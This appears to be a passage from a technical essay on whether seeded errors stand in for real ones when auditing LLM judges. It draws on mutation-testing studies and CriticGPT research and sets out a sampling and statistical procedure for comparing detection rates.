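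In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues examined whether the same tests catch real faults and mutants, which are copies of a program with small seeded errors. They collected 357 real faults from five Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared the test suite with and without a test that the developers had written to expose it. If that test also detected a mutant that the rest of the suite had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to that mutant. They found at least one coupled mutant for 73% of the faults.

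That figure is slightly inflated, because a new test can detect new mutants just by running code that no test had run before. Of the added tests that increased coverage, 94% detected a new mutant, compared with 59% of those that did not.

The other 95 faults had no coupled mutant. Just and colleagues judged that stronger or additional mutation operators could have imitated 32 of them, such as a call with two arguments in the wrong order. They could think of no suitable operator for the remaining 63, and in 37 of those the programmer had used a wrong or incomplete algorithm.

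Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, found a similar proportion at Google. They used their main dataset of 14.7 million mutants to study developers' habits. The more often developers had seen surviving mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote for it and the fewer new mutants survived. To study real faults, they used a separate set of 1,502 high-priority bugs and almost 400,000 mutants. For 70% of the bugs, at least one mutant survived the tests that existed before the fix but was caught by the tests that came with it. A developer who had seen that mutant in time might have written the test that exposes the bug.

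The 70% figure may also be somewhat high. Petrović and colleagues generated every mutant their operators allowed, while Google's tool normally makes one per line and shows at most seven per file. They also didn't separate each fix from other changes made at the same time, which Just and colleagues did by hand, so some of the new tests may have had nothing to do with the bug.

They read 50 of the bugs with no coupled mutant and found no obvious mutation operator for 23 of them. They concluded that mutation testing helps check whether programmers implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right one. For the same reason, simple edits are unlikely to imitate conceptual mistakes in LLM answers.

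### How mutants can be useful when the correlation is weak

The evidence on ranking is more mixed. Just and colleagues also compared automatically generated suites that detected a given fault with suites that missed it, scoring each pair only on mutants in code that both suites ran. On average, the suite that detected the fault had the higher mutation score 66% to 81% of the time, depending on the program, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

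Just and colleagues did not control for the number of tests. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) controlled for this in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, using real faults from four C programs and five Java programs. Among suites of the same size, mutation score correlated only weakly with real fault detection. They also cite a 2011 study by Namin and Kakarla, who reused Space and its 38 faults with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation. These results are compatible with the matching averages of 75% and 77%, because two measures can have similar averages even if neither predicts the other for a single suite.

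Yet Papadakis and colleagues also found that the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. Their explanation is that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real fault, so the rest added noise to the score. Titcheu Chekam and colleagues put the useful share of detectable mutants at about 2%, or 17% after removing redundant ones.

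Suppose that 2 of 100 mutants behave like a real fault, so that a suite that detects either one also detects the fault. Suite A detects 70 mutants, including both of these. Suite B detects 80 but misses both, so it scores higher than A without catching the fault. Across many suites with middling scores, cases like this make the correlation between mutation score and real fault detection weak. But a suite that detects 99 mutants must detect at least one of the two, and therefore the fault. This fits the pattern Titcheu Chekam and colleagues describe, in which real fault detection improves significantly only once mutation scores are high.

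A surviving mutant is worth investigating because it may be one of the few that matter. But when two suites are the same size, a mutation score of 75% rather than 70% is a poor reason to prefer one over the other. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen found similar results for LLM-written tests. Mutation scores were far better at distinguishing between models than between batches of tests written by the same model.

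There is still some dispute about how weak the correlation is. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues object that holding suite size constant can remove part of the effect under study, and that objection applies here too. The share of useful mutants also depends on how they are generated. In the Java comparison by Wang, Chen and colleagues, 52% of the mutants from one LLM-based tool were coupled to a real bug. Studies measure coupling differently, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 2%, but it suggests that better mutants would add less noise.

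Seeded errors may rank judges differently than real errors do, even when judges catch both at the same average rate. Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, tested eight techniques for ordering tests to reveal faults sooner. On average, the techniques looked about 20% better on mutants than on 357 real faults. After Luo and colleagues removed trivial and redundant mutants, the techniques looked about 3% worse than on real faults. But on some programs, the technique that did best on mutants was not the best on real faults. An auditor could likewise adjust the difficulty of seeded errors until judges catch them as often as real ones, and still not know which of two judges is better.

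### Inserted and natural errors in LLM outputs

The evidence for LLM outputs is much thinner. It is strongest for code, where tests written to catch seeded errors later rejected real agents' patches, as in SWE-ABS. For checklists, Mubric's revisions improved accuracy on real pairs of answers, but the gain from the seeded errors was small enough to be due to chance.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compares inserted and natural bugs directly. The paper is about CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that a human rater had already marked down for a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for other people to catch.

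Neither set is a fair sample, though. Contractors could test each bug on an LLM critic and were told to make sure the critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The natural bugs had all been noticed by a person, so that set leaves out the bugs people overlook. McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, but they suggest that raters miss many real errors.

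The ranking of critics depended partly on whether the bugs were inserted or natural. CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, and its basic version missed fewer of them than ChatGPT did. On natural bugs, that version's critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's, and McAleese and colleagues report that it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. But ChatGPT had also had more training. CriticGPT did better on natural bugs too when compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training.

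Natural errors can also be very hard to catch. In another experiment, contractors saw two ChatGPT solutions to a difficult programming problem, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. These models are now old, and current judges would probably do better on both seeded and natural bugs, so the contrast between the two is the useful part.

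Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a much larger gap in the opposite direction. They trained small models on worked solutions to multiplication problems and 4 × 4 Sudokus. A fifth of the solutions contained injected errors, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then gave the models solutions cut off just after an error and counted how often the models recognised it. Some errors were injected, and others came from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

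| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The injected errors in the multiplication problems were realistic. Wu and colleagues took 100 natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 injected errors for each place where one had occurred. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors exactly matched an injected one. So the models learned to recognise certain wrong lines inserted by a program, yet often missed the same kinds of line when a model had produced them. Wu and colleagues attribute this to context, because a model's own errors occur in the particular places where it tends to go wrong.

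These were tiny models checking work much like their own on toy problems. The gap may be much smaller for a large judge that grades another company's model and has not been trained on seeded errors. The result matters most to teams that use the same model as both judge and subject, or that have tuned their judge on seeded errors.

### Why seeded and real errors may differ

If a model can identify honey as unsafe for babies under 12 months, it will rarely write that honey is safe at six months. The errors left in its answers are more often ones it can't identify, and a judge based on the same model will tend to miss them too. Seeded errors can easily include ones the model would never have made.

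Suppose there are 100 possible errors in some subject. The model can detect 80 of them and avoids making 70 of those. Its answers can then contain the other 30, of which it can detect only 10. A judge that detects the same 80 errors would catch 80% of errors seeded from the full list, but 33% of the errors the model makes. A judge from another developer may detect some of the 20 that the model can't, though Rao and Callison-Burch found that even very different kinds of judge share many mistakes.

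Editing may also leave traces. When Wu and colleagues tried using LLMs to inject the errors, the output often pointed out the mistake or contained an implausible one. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell code with inserted bugs from code without them. Larger classifiers did this better than small ones, which did poorly, though a classifier can succeed by recognising the bug itself rather than signs of editing. The critics did not seem to depend on the same clues as the classifiers. They still caught about 54% of the inserted bugs in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong.

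An auditor can test for traces of editing by running the judge on the untouched originals and on copies with harmless edits. If the judge marks down the edited copies more often, it is reacting to the editing.

Real errors can also come in groups. If a model misreads who a contract's parties are, it may get the duties, payments and remedies wrong in a consistent way. That can make the errors harder to catch, because the answer doesn't contradict itself. Several unrelated errors, however, give the judge more chances. If the judge catches each of three independent errors 40% of the time, it catches at least one 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). If all three follow from one misreading, and the judge either notices the misreading or accepts everything, it still catches them only 40% of the time. A typical audit puts one error in each otherwise correct answer, so it tests neither situation.

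Errors are also much commoner in an audit than in normal use. This changes how much a flag means, even if the judge behaves the same way. Take the earlier judge with a detection rate of 65% and a false alarm rate of 15%:

| | Faulty outputs flagged | Good outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit: 120 errors, 60 harmless edits | 78 | 9 | 90% |
| Normal use: 50 errors in 1,000 outputs | about 33 | about 143 | 19% |

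Human graders may also read more carefully when every second answer contains an error than when they see one error a day, which is another reason to slip seeded errors into their ordinary work.

### Checking seeded errors against real ones

Some of these differences make seeded errors easier to catch than real ones and others make them harder, so a team can't work out the gap by reasoning about it. It has to collect real errors and measure:

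1. Draw a random sample of recent outputs. An expert reads each one with its sources, without seeing the suite's verdict.
2. A second expert confirms each error. They record its place, class and severity, using the same classes as for the seeded errors.
3. An expert corrects each faulty output, changing as little as possible.
4. The auditor seeds errors of the same classes into the corrected outputs.
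5. The suite grades every version, with the same rule for what counts as detection.

The sample has to be random because other ways of finding errors distort the result. If the errors all come from outputs that the suite marked as failures, its detection rate will be 100%. Errors from user complaints are likely to be the more obvious ones.

The corrected copy is needed because many detection rules compare a faulty output with a good original, and a real faulty output has no original. Seeding errors into these same copies also keeps the tasks alike, which Andrews and colleagues could not do. If an output has several real errors, the expert can correct them all and then restore them one at a time. Grading the untouched output is also useful, because the suite will be used on such outputs in practice.

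Some real errors will not fit any of the seeded classes. They belong in a separate group, because their share of all real errors shows how much the audit left out.

#### Separating the causes of a gap

Suppose the judge with the 65% detection rate now grades 125 real errors, with these results:

| Class | Seeded errors detected | Real errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 20 of 20 (100%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
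| Dropped condition | 8 of 20 (40%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Omitted warning | 6 of 20 (30%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| False premise (never seeded) | – | 5 of 25 (20%) |

The judge caught 51 of the 125 real errors, or 41%, compared with 65% of the seeded ones. Part of this 24-point gap arose because the audit had the wrong mix of error classes. The 100 real errors that fit a seeded class have the same mix as in the earlier example, where reweighting this judge's results gave an expected detection rate of 54%, so the mix accounts for 11 points. The judge caught 46 of those 100 errors, 8 points below the expected rate, because real errors were harder to catch than seeded ones of the same class. The other 25 real errors were false premises, and the judge caught 5 of them. Including them lowers the rate from 46% to 41%, which accounts for the last 5 points.

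Each part has a different remedy. Reweighting corrects the mix of error classes, and a new operator can cover false premises. If real errors within a class are harder, the auditor should read the real ones the judge missed and write seeded errors more like them. In this example it is too early to do that, because the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

The weights should come from the outputs the suite will grade, because weights taken from a public benchmark could get the mix of errors badly wrong. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), 72% of the errors in LLM-written code on a synthetic benchmark were failed checks on what the code did. On real projects, the most common error was trying to access an attribute that an object doesn't have, at 46% to 49% of the total.

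#### How many real errors are enough

Let *H₁* be the detection rate on *m₁* seeded errors, and *H₂* the rate on *m₂* real ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the numbers have to satisfy

H₁(1 − H₁)/m₁ + H₂(1 − H₂)/m₂ ≤ d² ÷ 7.85

For a 15-point difference, with 65% on seeded errors and 50% on real ones, this gives:

| Seeded errors | Real errors needed |
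|---|---|
| 120 | 258 |
| 167 | 167 |
| 500 | 104 |
| Unlimited | 88 |

Seeded errors take much less work to produce than real ones take to find, so it makes sense to seed several hundred. Even with that many, an expert has to read about 2,100 outputs to find 104 real errors if 5% of outputs contain one. Reading more outputs from task types where errors are common saves time, as long as the auditor weights the results back to the normal mix of tasks. Errors in the same output provide less information than independent ones, so the number of errors needed rises by the same factor as before, 1 + (k − 1)ρ.

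Few teams will have enough real errors to compare every class this closely. With 30 seeded and 30 real errors in a class, the comparison will reliably detect only differences in catch rate of about 35 percentage points or more.

Finding no statistically significant difference between a judge's catch rates on seeded and real errors doesn't prove that the rates are the same. If a judge catches 65% of 500 seeded errors and 64 of 104 real ones (62%), the 95% interval for the gap runs from 14 points worse on real errors to 7 points better. That rules out a 15-point drop on real errors but not a 10-point drop.

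Checking the ranking takes fewer real errors, because both judges can grade the same ones. Suppose that out of 104 real errors, two judges both catch 50 and both miss 30. Judge A alone catches 18, and judge B alone catches 6. If the judges were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would happen only about 2% of the time. So A is probably better at catching real errors, although their catch rates differ by only about 12 points (65.4% and 53.8%). If A also caught more of the seeded errors, and their false alarm rates are similar, the seeded audit probably gave the right ranking.

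The comparison between seeded and real errors applies to the model that produced the real errors. A newer model may get fewer values wrong, so that false premises make up a larger share of its errors, or it may make mistakes that are harder for the judge to detect. When the model changes, the team should read a new random sample of outputs before relying on the old comparison.
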